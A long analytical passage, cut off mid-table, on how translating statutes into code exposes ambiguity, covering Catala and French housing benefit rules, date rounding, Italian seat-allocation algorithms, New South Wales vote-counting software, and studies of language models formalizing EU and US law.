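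The group also found signs of choices made by the CNAF's programmers. The application form requires the date on which a child was conceived, which is medical information, probably because it makes the calculation easier. The form also simplifies the applicant's family situation in a way that could confuse people. The rules on the border between two benefits favour the claimant, which may have gone unnoticed. These findings are more tentative than the errors in the orders, because the group inferred the programmers' reasons from the forms and the CNAF's computing department answered few of their questions. The later article, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, sorts such "unnoticed micro-choices" into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

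The group also interviewed ten officials in the ministries that write and oversee the rules. In the housing ministry, engineers rather than lawyers draft them, and the ministry rewrites any rule the CNAF says it can't implement. The ministries have no access to the code the CNAF runs, and lack the expertise to inspect or reproduce it. An official who wanted to know how the software applies an unclear sentence would therefore have to rely on the CNAF's account. Outsiders can at least inspect the reading encoded in the independent program, although it can't show them which reading CRISTAL uses.

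### One month after 31 January

The housing benefit program also led the group to a kind of ambiguity that a computer can search for systematically. French benefit rules often add months or years to a date. One month after 15 January is 15 February, but one month after 31 January would be 31 February, which doesn't exist. Monat and colleagues compared how different software handles such dates. For 2023, the possible answers are:

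| Method | One month after 31 January 2023 | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Round down to the last day of the month | 28 February | Java's date library, a popular Python add-on, French civil procedure for deadlines |
| Round up to the first day of the next month | 1 March | an option in Catala |
| Carry the extra days over | 3 March | Coreutils, and the library that Catala used at first |
| Refuse to answer | error | Catala's later default |

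Under the third method, someone whose one-month period starts on 1 February 2023 has a deadline of 1 March, which is earlier than the deadline for someone whose period started the day before. Monat and colleagues proved that with consistent rounding up or down, a later start never leads to an earlier deadline.

Even with consistent rounding, adding to dates doesn't work like ordinary addition. If you round down, two months after 31 March is 31 May, but adding one month twice gives 30 April and then 30 May. The order can matter too. Adding a day and then a month to 30 March gives 30 April, while adding the month first gives 1 May. (The article's own example starts from 31 March, but both orders then give 1 May.) A programmer who simplifies a calculation can therefore change somebody's deadline by accident. In spreadsheets, one standard function gives 28 February 2022 as the date when someone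 born on 29 February 2004 turns 18, while another gives her age that day as 17.

A check that flagged every date that might need rounding would produce many useless warnings. Suppose a rule asks whether one month after some date falls on or before 15 March. Rounding only ever chooses between the last day of one month and the first day of the next, so it can't affect the answer. Monat and colleagues look instead for results that depend on the rounding, such as this rule from the housing benefit program:

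1. Take a person's date of birth and add two years.
2. Go back to the first day of that month.
3. Check whether today is earlier than this limit.

The second birthday of someone born on 29 February 2020 would fall on 29 February 2022, which does not exist. Rounding down to 28 February sets the limit at 1 February, while rounding up to 1 March sets it at 1 March. As a result, 10 February 2022 is before the limit only if the birthday is rounded up. A programmer reading the code would be unlikely to spot that a one-day difference in rounding moves the limit by a month.

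The analysis compares the two kinds of rounding without running the program on every date. It tracks the possible year, month and day of each date, for example "the day is 29, the month is February and the year is divisible by four". For the rule above, it finds that the two kinds of rounding give different results only if the birthday is 29 February and today is in February two years later. The programmer can show this case to a lawyer. If the analysis finds no dates where the results differ, this proves that rounding can't affect the result. The analysis uses approximations, so it can raise false alarms, but none occurred in the housing benefit code. The rule above was one of the two problems it found there automatically.

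Someone still has to decide which answer the law requires. Several housing benefit rules compare a claimant's age with a fixed number. The program receives a date of birth, so the same difficulty arises for people born on 29 February. Catala now stops with an error whenever a date needs rounding, unless the programmer has specified a direction for that part of the program. The team chose to round up and wrote "date rounding increasing" in the code, which records the choice, but was still seeking clarification from the agencies. They thought it would be better to calculate the result both ways and use the one more favourable to the claimant, which would fit the general principle for interpreting French social security law.

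The published code for this age check appears to contain a mistake unrelated to rounding. Going by its name, the check should test whether someone's age is at or below a target, but as printed it returns true once the person has reached the target. A 40-year-old would pass a test for being 20 or younger. Monat and colleagues give 1 March as the doubtful day, which is correct if the comparison is reversed. As printed, the doubtful day would be 28 February. The mistake may exist only in the article, but if it is also in the program, the rounding analysis wouldn't catch it, because that analysis doesn't check whether a comparison points the right way.

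### Lawyers and programmers in pairs

Catala's designers rely on people to catch such mistakes. They interviewed lawyers and programmers in a large French agency. The lawyers there write a detailed specification in French, and the programmers turn it into code, often without reading the statute. The specification was often incomplete or ambiguous, and the programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it meant. Such a call can settle an ambiguity without leaving a record of it in the statute, the specification or the code.

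With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together. The programmer writes the code while the lawyer checks it against the paragraph of the statute above it. They can also run an invented case, and the program lists the provisions it used to reach the result. *Catala moving towards the future of legal expert systems* (2022), by Huttner and Merigoux, proposes both the language and this way of working. It argues that public agencies need to comply with data protection law and make their algorithms transparent.

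The team coded part of section 121 in four two-hour sessions. Coding the housing benefits took 50 hours of pair work for 106 pages of law and regulations, or about two pages an hour. Legal research and other programming tasks took another 120 hours. Merigoux and colleagues put the total at one and a half to two person-months for 7,000 lines of code. This seems like little work for a program that covers €18 billion of spending a year, but it excludes the work of keeping the code up to date, and the team included the language's designer. The 15 teams that coded a US bankruptcy rule in under five hours had less time and lacked his experience.

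In 2021, Merigoux and colleagues tested how well lawyers can check Catala code, using 18 law students with no programming experience. After a 30-minute introduction to the project and 15 minutes on section 121, the students spent ten minutes reading the code for subsection (a) and answered questions about it. They then discussed the code with its authors for 15 minutes and answered the same questions again. One question was whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. The code's authors had secretly reversed a comparison in it, the same kind of mistake that seems to have entered the published age check three years later.

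Seven students answered yes to that question in the second round, and only two of them had spotted the error. Merigoux and his co-authors call this "very encouraging" after a two-hour course, but the other five were ready to certify incorrect code just after discussing it with the people who wrote it. An experienced tax lawyer would probably do better than these French students reading American tax law, but the test suggests that a pair shouldn't rely on the lawyer's reading alone. A single test case, such as a seller who had owned and lived in her home for all five years, would have exposed the reversed comparison, because the program would have refused her.

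Pair work is better suited to ambiguities that one person notices and can discuss with the other. It still produces only one translation, so it can't expose a choice that both people make without noticing. Catala's layout helps a little, because later readers can compare each piece of code with the law and may see a meaning that the pair missed.

The family and housing benefit encodings ran alongside the government's systems without replacing them. The family benefit encoding powers a public online simulator, and the housing benefit encoding served as a research tool. Catala is free to use. According to its OCaml package page, *catala*, users should start by collecting every law, executive order and earlier case that affects the calculation, then annotate them article by article. The compiler can turn the finished program into a PDF for lawyers to read. The Catala project's guide is mainly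 for programmers and makes them responsible for explaining the language to the lawyers they work with. Since 2025, researchers have also tested using language models to translate legal text into Catala.

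## An election law that allows three different computations

The Italian law for electing the Chamber of Deputies is ambiguous because it doesn't fix the order in which officials carry out its operations, and the order can change who wins a seat. Each operation has a clear result, unlike adding one month to 31 January, which has no agreed result. Silvia Crafa, a computer scientist at the University of Padua, discovered the ambiguity when she rewrote part of the law as an algorithm. Her 2023 technical report, *Sull’indeterminatezza della procedura di attribuzione dei seggi nella legge elettorale italiana*, sets out three algorithms that fit the text. *Algorithmic Thinking for the Legal Writing* (Crafa, 2024) discusses what they mean for drafting.

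*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) then ran all three computations on the votes from the September 2022 general election, which was held under a law known as the Rosatellum. Parliament has since approved a replacement, according to Quotidiano di Ragusa's *Legge elettorale Stabilicum* (2026).

### Three ways to distribute the seats

In 2022 the Chamber had 400 seats. Voters in single-member districts filled 147, voters abroad filled eight, and the other 245 went to party lists in 27 constituencies. A national office first divided these 245 seats among the qualifying coalitions and parties. The centre-right coalition received 114, the centre-left coalition 68, the Five Star Movement 41, Azione–Italia Viva 21 and a South Tyrolean list one.

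Article 83(1)(h) governs the next stage, in which the office spreads each coalition's or party's seats over the constituencies. In every constituency, the office has to:

1. Divide the total vote by the number of seats to get the number of votes per seat, ignoring any fraction.
2. Divide each party's vote by that number. A party with a result of 2.6 gets two seats immediately, and 0.6 is its decimal part.
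3. Give the remaining seats to the parties with the largest decimal parts.
4. Exclude from step 3 any party that has already received its national total.

The office then checks the national totals. A party with too many seats gives up those it won with its smallest decimal parts, and these go, if possible, to a party in the same constituency that has too few.

The article doesn't specify whether the office should finish all four steps in one constituency before starting the next. Crafa's three algorithms answer this differently:

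| | Order of operations | When the office applies the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | All four steps in the first constituency, then all four in the second, and so on | Before giving out each remaining seat |
| B | Whole-number seats in every constituency, then the remaining seats, one constituency at a time | Before giving out each remaining seat |
| C | Whole-number seats in every constituency, then the remaining seats in every constituency | Once, between the two stages |

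Crafa considers A the most natural interpretation of the text. B resembles an Italian electoral law of 1993, which required officials to start with the least populated constituency. Parliamentary documents suggest that officials use C.

### An example with ten seats

Suppose a country has two constituencies, North and South, each with five seats and 100,000 votes, so a seat costs 20,000 votes. There are two lists, Red and Blue:

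| | Red votes | Blue votes | Red votes ÷ 20,000 | Blue votes ÷ 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 52,000 | 48,000 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| South | 56,000 | 44,000 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Country | 108,000 | 92,000 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

Nationally, Red first gets five seats and Blue gets four. Blue gets the tenth because its remainder of 0.6 is larger than Red's 0.4, so each list is entitled to five.

With algorithm A, an office that starts in North gives each list two seats there and gives the remaining seat to Red, which has the larger decimal part. In South, each list again gets two seats. Red now has five seats, its national total, so the office excludes Red and gives the last seat to Blue, even though Red's decimal part is 0.8 and Blue's is 0.2.

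With algorithm C, the office first gives each list two seats in each constituency. Neither list has reached five seats, so the office excludes neither, and Red wins the remaining seat in both places. Red now has six seats and Blue four. Red has to give one back in North, where its decimal part was smaller.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| A, starting in North | Red 3, Blue 2 | Red 2, Blue 3 |
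| A, starting in South | Red 2, Blue 3 | Red 3, Blue 2 |
| C, in either order | Red 2, Blue 3 | Red 3, Blue 2 |

Suppose each list fills its seats from the top. If the office uses A and starts in North, the third Red candidate in North and the third Blue candidate in South enter parliament. If it uses C, the third Blue candidate in North and the third Red candidate in South enter instead, and each list still has five seats.

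### Running the law on the votes of 2022

Coppola wrote a program that computes the names of the deputies from the votes in each municipality. Using algorithm C, it matched the official result by name for 389 of the 391 seats it covered, which excluded the Aosta Valley and overseas seats. The 146 single-member seats were an easy test, since the candidate with the most votes wins. Matching 243 of the 245 seats filled from party lists is more impressive.

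Both mismatches involve seats that the Chamber's elections committee began investigating in July 2025. In Tuscany, the regional office's minutes contain two inconsistent sets of percentages, which lead to different winners. In Puglia, the result depends on two decimal parts so close that the committee couldn't settle it from the verified vote counts.

The comparison by name also exposed mistakes in Coppola's reading of the law. Constituencies are divided into smaller areas called colleges, and when a party has to give up a seat in one college, another party may receive it in a different one. An earlier version of the program kept such seats in the same college, which put about two dozen deputies in the wrong place. Coppola corrected this and two similar errors by consulting the official minutes. All three were in parts of the program that A, B and C share, so correcting them didn't favour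 one algorithm over another.

He then compared the algorithms. The "documented order" below is the order in which the national office's worksheets list the constituencies.

| Run | Result |
|---|---|
| A against C, documented order | Four deputies lose their seats to four others |
| A, documented order against reverse order | Six deputies lose their seats to six others |
| A, 1,000 random orders | 560 different outcomes |
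| C, documented, reverse and 50 random orders | The same deputies every time |
| B, documented order | Two seats left unassigned |

Algorithms A and C first diverge in Sardinia, the second-to-last constituency in the worksheets, which has two remaining seats. The centre-right takes the first under both, with a decimal part of 0.9611. Under C, the second goes to the Five Star Movement, with 0.6781. Under A, Five Star and Azione–Italia Viva have already reached their national totals, so the seat goes to the centre-left, with 0.0062. The centre-left has then reached its national total too, so it loses a seat to the centre-right in the last constituency, Trentino-Alto Adige, despite having a decimal part of 0.8562 to the centre-right's 0.0124.

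The choice of computation also affects people in other regions. Under C, Five Star is three seats over its total and gives back three in Lombardy, but under A it gives back only two. Under C, the third Lombard seat goes to the centre-right, and the later stages assign it to Umberto Bossi, the founder of the Lega party, who isn't in parliament under A.

The table of constituencies annexed to the law lists Trentino-Alto Adige seventh instead of last, and A gives a worse result when applied to Coppola's figures in that order. The centre-left wins its seat in Trentino-Alto Adige early, so it has already reached 68 when the office comes to Sardinia's second remaining seat. The centre-right has used up its decimal part in Sardinia and all the other parties have reached their totals, so no party can take the seat. An office that chose the most natural algorithm and the law's own list of constituencies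 therefore could not complete this stage.

Coppola's vote data differ from the certified counts by up to 0.06 percent of a party's national vote. To check whether this mattered, he altered the votes at random by that amount 100 times, and A and C differed by the same eight people every time. With changes five times as large, A and C differed by exactly those eight people in 47 of 100 runs.

The 560 outcomes show how much A leaves open. Coppola uses random orders only to explore what the text permits, and a real office would probably follow a conventional order rather than a random one. Roberto Rampi, a Democratic Party candidate who didn't win a seat in 2022, gets one in 707 of the 1,000 orders. After extending the test to 15 million orders, Coppola found 140 people who win a seat under some orders but not others.

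### When the party totals change

Every party gets its correct national total under C, and under A in both the documented and the reverse order, because the final correction moves surplus seats to parties that have too few. The choice of algorithm then affects only which of a party's candidates win and where. That still matters in Italy because the constitution leaves deputies free to vote as they like, and 39 of those elected in 2022 had changed parliamentary group by March 2025.

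A does worse with random orders. Of the 1,000 Coppola tried, 619 preserved the party totals and 292 left one or two seats empty. The other 89 filled every seat but moved one from a centre-right party to a rival. In these cases the constituency stage left a seat unfilled, and the later distribution among colleges gave it to a different party. Coppola's remark that all completed variants agree on every party's seat count is therefore true only of the documented runs.

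Under B, the two unassigned seats are in Sardinia and eastern Sicily. By the time the office reaches them, every party except the centre-right has its full total, and the centre-right has already used its decimal part in both places. The final correction can't fill the seats, because it only moves surplus seats and B hasn't produced any. If the program continues anyway, a later stage fills one of them with an extra Democratic Party deputy, which leaves the Lega and Forza Italia each one seat short. B left between one and three seats unfilled in 45.7 percent of the random orders.

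Crafa claims in her 2024 article that B always assigns the expected number of seats. Coppola's result contradicts this, and so does Crafa's own earlier technical report. There she notes that seats went unassigned under the similar 1993 law in the elections of 1994, 1996 and 2001. Officials gave those seats to the parties entitled to them, in the constituencies where those parties had their highest remainders. The law used in 2022 has no such rule for this stage.

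### Clear sentences in an unclear order

Article 83(1)(h) is ambiguous because of the word "already". Whether a party has already reached its total number of seats depends on when you check, and the text doesn't specify when. A lawyer reading one sentence at a time could miss this, because dividing the votes, giving out whole seats and ranking the decimal parts are all precise operations. The exclusion is also clear at any given moment, since a party either has its full number of seats or doesn't.

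Crafa found the problem because an algorithm that repeats steps for every constituency must process the constituencies in some order, which led her to ask whether the order made any difference. The order doesn't affect the first two steps, because the calculation in each constituency uses only local votes. But the exclusion uses a running total from the constituencies already processed, so its effect depends on which ones came first.

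Someone could easily write the same program without asking that question. The most obvious code, algorithm A, handles one constituency at a time. In the documented order, it runs to the end and gives every party the right total. Testing it on a single constituency wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the order matters only when there are at least two. Running the program again in a different order would reveal it.

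### Is established practice enough?

Coppola claims only that the three algorithms are *algorithmically admissible* interpretations, meaning that each carries out exactly the operations in the text, in an order the text allows, and makes only the choices the text leaves open. An admissible interpretation can still be legally wrong, because lawyers also consider the rest of the statute, its history, official practice and the constitution.

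The law's procedure for taking back surplus seats favours C over B, because it would never be used under B. The constitution also favours C, since it would be hard to reconcile with an arbitrary order of constituencies, as in A, or an incomplete Chamber, as in B. Coppola accepts that a full legal analysis might find C the only lawful interpretation. Crafa leaves open whether all three have the same legal force.

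You could argue that the ambiguity does no harm if C is the only lawful interpretation and officials consistently use it. C also has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on the order of constituencies, provided no ties occur. Coppola proves this, and his program found no ties in 2022.

But outsiders can't easily confirm the practice. According to Crafa, the interior ministry's manual for the officials who count the votes isn't public. She inferred from other documents, including a 2020 parliamentary report on the previous election, that they use C. The report's wording resembles A, and only its tables show that the office had used C. A programmer who relied on the statute and the report's explanation could still choose the wrong algorithm.

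The practice Crafa could reconstruct also leaves some questions open. The law doesn't cover certain ties between decimal parts when the office corrects the totals. Crafa also found nothing in the documents to settle whether the office should remove all of one party's surplus seats before turning to the next party, or first make every transfer that can stay within a single constituency.

Established practice can therefore make results consistent while officials follow it, but it doesn't let a voter or a losing candidate check the result from the law alone. Crafa's proposed amendment would fix the main problem with little rewriting. Under it, the office would give out the whole-number seats first, then share the remaining seats only among parties whose whole-number seats fall short of their totals. She leaves the order of the corrections for Parliament to clarify. Neither Quotidiano di Ragusa's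 summary of the new law nor Il Tempo's report on the final vote in the Chamber, *Legge elettorale, il centrodestra vince la partita*, mentions whether the law specifies the order of these operations.

### The vote count in New South Wales

In the Australian state of New South Wales, software counted the votes, and its method changed between elections. In *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting*, Conway, Blom and colleagues (2016) wrote their own program to count the state's council elections and compared its results with the official ones. Voters there rank the candidates, and when a candidate exceeds a quota, the surplus votes go to the voters' next choices. The surplus votes are chosen at random, apparently meant to come only from the candidate's "last transfer", a term the legislation doesn't define precisely.

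The electoral commission's software specification contains two incompatible definitions. The prose includes only the votes that took the candidate over the quota, but the pseudocode immediately after it can also include votes from earlier transfers.

This affected the 2012 election in the town of Griffith. Paul Rossetto received 83 votes from candidates who had already won, then another 99 when a losing candidate was eliminated, which took him over the quota. Under the law's prose, only the 99 were available to pass on, but the official count used all 182. This helped Alison Balind overtake Rina Mercuri, who would otherwise have been slightly ahead.

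Because the sampling is random, Conway and colleagues ran each count a million times. Mercuri had about a 91 percent chance of winning under the prose and about a 10 percent chance under the pseudocode. Coppola says the error demonstrably changed the result, but Conway and colleagues say only that it probably did. They also warn that their own count could be wrong because the legislation is so vague.

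An expert had certified that the specification matched the law, and a testing company had certified that the software matched the specification, but both missed the contradiction. Conway and colleagues noticed it only after spending days trying to explain why their results differed from the official ones. In a similar case in 2008, different software had passed on only the votes from the final transfer, so the rule in use changed when the commission changed its software.

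The commission corrected the error, but Conway and colleagues found two more apparent errors in the 2016 elections. One involved three-way ties for last place, which the specification also leaves ambiguous. The commission had explained informally how it resolves such ties, but its software seems to have eliminated the wrong candidate in three of them. Conway and colleagues couldn't confirm why because the source code isn't public.

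## Language models as translators of statutes

Conway and colleagues could check the New South Wales vote count only because they wrote a second program. Few statutes get a second program, because even the first translation can take months. Language models make extra translations cheap. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Julius Vernie and Matthias Grabmair of the Technical University of Munich had nine models formalize the same ten provisions of EU law and compared the results. Their experiments used about five million tokens in total (the word fragments that models read and write), which costs far less than months of a programmer's time.

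Using a model to translate statutes also removes the person most likely to notice an ambiguity. A human coder who is unsure where a bracket belongs can ask the drafter, but a model usually returns finished code containing one reading. The prompt can make this worse. Vernie and Grabmair told their models to return only the formalization, without explanations, and to keep remarks about their choices out of the labels. One example of a bad label in their prompt calls a condition ambiguous but mostly accepted. These instructions keep the labels tidy but leave every choice the model makes unrecorded.

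A model can even produce code that doesn't resolve an ambiguity, if the target format allows it. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, had a model turn data breach laws from 13 US states into Python, and the code passed 89.4 percent of their tests. But the tests check whether the model correctly labelled the parts of each provision, such as its conditions and exceptions. In their example from Maryland, a company may delay telling people about a breach if the police say that telling them would impede an investigation, or while it works out how far the breach extends. The Python code lists both conditions without specifying whether either one is enough. The code still runs because it describes the law without applying it to cases.

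### Nine trees for each provision

Vernie and Grabmair chose provisions with nested conditions and a yes-or-no result, such as whether a contract term is unfair or whether the processing of personal data is lawful. Their method has five steps:

1. **Formalize.** Each model turns the provision into a tree, with the legal result at the top and its conditions below. The connections can be AND, OR, NAND ("not all of these") or NOR ("none of these"). The models see only the text of the provision, and the prompt asks for the checklist a lawyer would use.
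2. **Match.** Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine models, groups the nodes from different trees that express the same legal concept.
3. **Find the shared questions.** For each pair of trees, a program takes the lowest concepts that both contain and treats them as yes-or-no inputs. It ignores everything below them.
4. **Search.** The solver Z3 lists minimal sets of facts on which the two trees give different results.
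5. **Describe.** Claude Opus 4.6 turns a selection of these sets into short stories, each ending with a question for a lawyer.

The prompts use the term "rulemaps" for the trees. The Rulemapping Group collaborated on the research, so the method might also suit the diagrams in Germany's "Law as Code" pilots.

### A toy pair of trees

Vernie and Grabmair illustrate the method with an invented rule. An organization may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The next paragraph requires deletion if "(a)" the retention period has expired; "(b)" the person has requested erasure. No "and" or "or" joins the two conditions, so there are two possible trees:

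```
Tree A                             Tree B
May keep the data: AND             May keep the data: AND
  legal basis                        legal basis
  no ground for deletion: NOR        no ground for deletion: NAND
    period expired                     period expired
    erasure requested                  erasure requested: OR

through channel 1

through channel 2
```

The matching step pairs five nodes. Tree B also lists two channels for making a request, which have no counterpart in tree A, so the comparison ignores them. This leaves three inputs: the legal basis, the expired period and the request. Without a legal basis, neither tree lets the organization keep the data. With one, the results are:

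| Period expired | Erasure requested | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | keep | keep |
| yes | no | delete | **keep** |
| no | yes | delete | **keep** |
| yes | yes | delete | delete |

Suppose the solver first finds the second row. It tries to drop each fact in turn. It can't drop the legal basis, the expired period or the missing request, because changing any one of them makes the trees agree. So it records all three facts, excludes that combination and searches again. It finds the third row, and then proves that no other disagreement exists.

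Dropping irrelevant facts matters more in bigger trees. If both trees also included a test for whether the data were medical, but the result made no difference to this dispute, the solver would leave that fact out. The program also finds the lowest node at which the trees must give different answers, which here is the ground for deletion.

In the final step, the second row becomes a story in which a hospital holds a patient's records on a statutory basis, the retention period expired last month, and the patient hasn't asked for erasure. Under tree A the hospital may not keep the records, but under tree B it may.

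The method can't detect disagreements below the shared questions. If tree B's channels were a letter and a web form, a request by phone would fail under tree B, but someone using tree A might accept it. Vernie and Grabmair therefore report the *coverage* of each comparison, or how much of the two trees it includes. This comparison includes all five of tree A's nodes and five of tree B's seven, so its coverage is the geometric mean of 5/5 and 5/7, about 0.85.

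### How often the trees disagreed

Nine trees for each of ten provisions make 90 trees and 360 pairs of trees for the same provision. Of the pairs with coverage below 0.2, 97 percent gave the same result in every case, but only because the two trees had so few questions in common. Vernie and Grabmair therefore kept the 304 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4. Roughly half of these disagreed in at least one case.

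Each disagreeing pair had between one and 58,283 minimal fact sets. Most of a pair's sets are minor variations on a few disagreements, so the totals don't measure how many ambiguities a provision has.

The rank correlation between coverage and the number of these sets was only +0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even in the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, 58 percent disagreed somewhere. Vernie and Grabmair conclude that similar structure doesn't predict agreement. This is a good reason not to judge a translation by its resemblance to another, which was the method used in the text comparison of the Australian copyright coders. But coverage measures how many concepts two trees share, not whether they connect them in the same way. The toy trees have high coverage but disagree because of one connective. Trees with more shared questions also have more combinations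 of facts on which they can disagree.

Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other model in 71 percent of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5 in only 32 percent. These rates don't measure quality, since a model that found a reading the others had missed would disagree often. Each model formalized each provision only once, so some differences may be due to chance. Asking the same model several times, as researchers have done with software requirements, would help distinguish chance variation from real differences between models.

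### Police use of biometric categorization

Vernie and Grabmair reduced the disagreements to 148 representative cases and describe two of them in detail. The first concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions and some other traits. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

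In the scenario, a company sells the police a system that infers people's race from their faces. The system isn't for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets. The trees by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allow it because they treat law enforcement as a separate exception. The trees by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit it because, as Vernie and Grabmair explain, they also require the data to have a lawful source. The ninth tree, by DeepSeek-V3.2, doesn't contain this choice.

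According to Vernie and Grabmair, the European Commission and the civil society group AlgorithmWatch disagree about the same words. The Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while AlgorithmWatch argues for a narrower reading. The comparison therefore found a real dispute, although people had already noticed it.

The trees that prohibit the system may not express the narrower reading correctly. In Claude's tree, the exception applies only if all its conditions hold. If those conditions are the two in the scenario, a research lab that labels lawfully acquired photographs wouldn't qualify, because it isn't the police. But the Act exempts "any" such labelling. A coding mistake and a legitimate reading can give the same answer in one scenario, so a lawyer's agreement with that answer doesn't show that the tree is correct.

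The scenario also gives the system a medical use, which is irrelevant to this exception. The solver presumably included it to keep the scenario from falling under another ban in Article 5, on inferring emotions at work or school, which has a medical exception. A lawyer reading the scenario could easily assume that the medical use matters here.

### Shared mistakes and unverified matches

The second case was a coding mistake. A gym manager writes a clause on the spot limiting the gym's liability for injuries to €500. Maria, a new member, has no chance to change it, and the manager can't prove that they negotiated it. The EU directive on unfair contract terms applies to terms that the parties haven't individually negotiated. Kimi's tree puts a term in this category only if the business drafted it in advance and also can't prove negotiation, so it excludes Maria's clause. The trees by Claude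 and GLM require only one of these conditions, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

They also found that Kimi's and GLM's trees share a mistake. Both define a term that was not negotiated as one drafted in advance, but the directive gives advance drafting only as one case in which a term automatically counts as not negotiated. Comparing the two trees can't reveal the mistake, because both contain it. Models trained on similar texts may share many such mistakes.

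The results also depend on the matching step, which nobody has fully verified. Vernie and Grabmair had three models match the trees for three provisions, five times each. Only Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent on all three. GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent matches for Article 5, and Qwen 3.6-plus never produced a usable result for it. But a consistent model can repeat the same error. Vernie and Grabmair inspected some matches by hand and found them mostly accurate, though some nodes that belonged together had been left apart.

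A missed match can hide a disagreement because the program ignores the unmatched parts of the trees. A false match can also hide one. If the model matched "consent" with "explicit consent", the solver would treat them as the same fact and never find the case of someone who consented only implicitly. It's hard to create a set of correct matches for testing because two lawyers might match the same nodes differently. Vernie and Grabmair also didn't test whether the stories faithfully describe the solver's facts.

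### Looking for a known inconsistency in section 121

Vernie and Grabmair didn't tell their models where to look for ambiguity. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, by Borchuluun Yadamsuren, Steven Platt and Miguel Diaz, starts from a problem that Lawsky had already identified, the unclear rule for prorating a married couple's exclusion under section 121. They tried three increasingly specific prompts on GPT-4o through the ordinary ChatGPT website. They then repeated the prompts with a Prolog translation of the section attached. The percentages show how many of the three relevant provisions each answer cited and applied properly:

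| Content of the prompt | Without Prolog | With Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Find any inconsistencies in the section | missed, 66% | missed, 66% |
| Two of its rules sometimes both apply and give different outcomes | missed, 33% | missed, 66% |
| The phrase "whichever is applicable" seems inconsistent | found, 100% | found, 66% |

GPT-4o explained the ambiguity only when the prompt quoted the ambiguous phrase, so it didn't find the problem on its own. This is weak evidence because Yadamsuren and colleagues ran each prompt once and a single person scored the answers. One answer marked as a miss came close. Given the first prompt and the Prolog code, GPT-4o pointed out that the section doesn't make clear how the reduced exclusion fits with the fallback formula for joint filers.

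The Prolog code itself needed a lot of repair. GPT-4o wrote the first version and, when asked to check it, acknowledged that it had left out some of the section's rules. Yadamsuren and colleagues ran the code in an online editor and fed the error messages back to GPT-4o until it worked. Later, with help from GPT-5, they compared an expanded version with Lawsky's published code and found four serious mistakes:

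- It contained only one reading of the proration rule.
- It prorated the exclusion by how long the seller had lived in the home, but the statute uses the shortest of three periods: ownership, use and the time since the last exclusion.
- It reduced the exclusion for people who had moved for a listed reason, such as a new job, even if they met the full two-year test.
- It let one spouse's history of ownership and use qualify both spouses.

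The first mistake matters most for finding ambiguity. GPT-4o encoded one of the two readings without recording the other, so no search of its code could have found a conflict between them. The version attached to the prompts was an earlier draft of the same program and probably had the same flaw, which may be why attaching it didn't help.

The repaired program calculates the exclusion under both readings and searches for facts on which they differ. Suppose one spouse qualifies in full and the other has earned P months out of 24. The two readings give:

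- separate proration: $250,000 + $250,000 × P/24
- joint proration: $500,000 × P/24

The difference is $250,000 × (1 − P/24), which is $125,000 at 12 months, about $10,400 at 23 months, and zero at 24 months.

Joint proration requires combining the couple's two periods into one, and the statute doesn't specify how. The formula above uses the shorter period, and Lawsky's solver code also tries the longer period and the average. With the average, (24 + P)/2, joint proration gives exactly the same amount as separate proration, so the inconsistency disappears. The repaired Prolog program reproduced this pattern.

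Yadamsuren and colleagues contrast the program's 100 percent success with GPT-4o's 33 percent. The comparison isn't fair because they had added the second reading to the program after consulting Lawsky's work. The study shows that a solver can map where two known readings differ, but a person supplied the second reading. Yadamsuren and colleagues don't report how many hours the repairs took.

### Translating French law into Catala

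The published Catala programs allow a larger test of machine translation, because each provision appears beside code that people wrote for it. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, divided them into 591 examples on housing and family benefits, inheritance and income tax. They used 416 for training, 86 for tuning and 89 for testing. The models received the French text along with human-written declarations of its concepts, so people had already done part of the interpretation.

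GPT-4.1's training data probably included no Catala. Only 2.2 percent of its output had valid syntax when the prompt contained no sample translations. One sample raised this to 46.1 percent, and 16 samples raised it to 88.8 percent. The best model that Lorenzo and colleagues trained, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, reached 93.3 percent, and the worst reached 25.8 percent.

Nobody knows how often the valid code gets the law wrong. Lorenzo and colleagues measured the code's similarity to the human version rather than running it on test cases, because the few available tests apply to whole programs. The best model scored 61.2 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, a similarity score that also considers the structure of the code. Such scores can penalize correct code. In one example, the model wrote that a rule applies up to and including 30 April, while the human version had "before 1 May".

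Other differences change the result. In a housing benefit provision, the human code applies an amount until the end of September 2023, but the model's code applies it until the end of December. If the programmers had coded a new amount from October, Catala might report a conflict. If they hadn't, the program could use an outdated amount for three months without warning. In two further examples, the model invented dates that didn't appear in the text. A careful coder would have left the dates blank and looked for them elsewhere in the law.

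In another example, the model omitted an exception beginning "sauf s'il s'agit" ("except in the case of") and added a date condition that is not in the text. The code was also invalid, so it could not run.

The test also compares each output with only one human translation, so a model would lose points for choosing a different but legitimate reading and gain them for copying a choice the human coder made but didn't record. Lorenzo and colleagues suggest using models to draft code for the lawyer and programmer who work on a text together. This could save many hours, but the pair would then be checking the model's reading instead of working out their own. The law students were ready to certify code with a reversed comparison, which shows how easily readers can approve code that looks right.

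### Asking for a list of ambiguities

It's simpler to skip the code and ask a model what is ambiguous. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, did this with the 20 laws that came up most often in Greek parliamentary debates in 2025. They asked Llama 3.3 to list every ambiguity and put each into one of four categories. It flagged 312:

| Category | Share | Example |
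|---|---|---|
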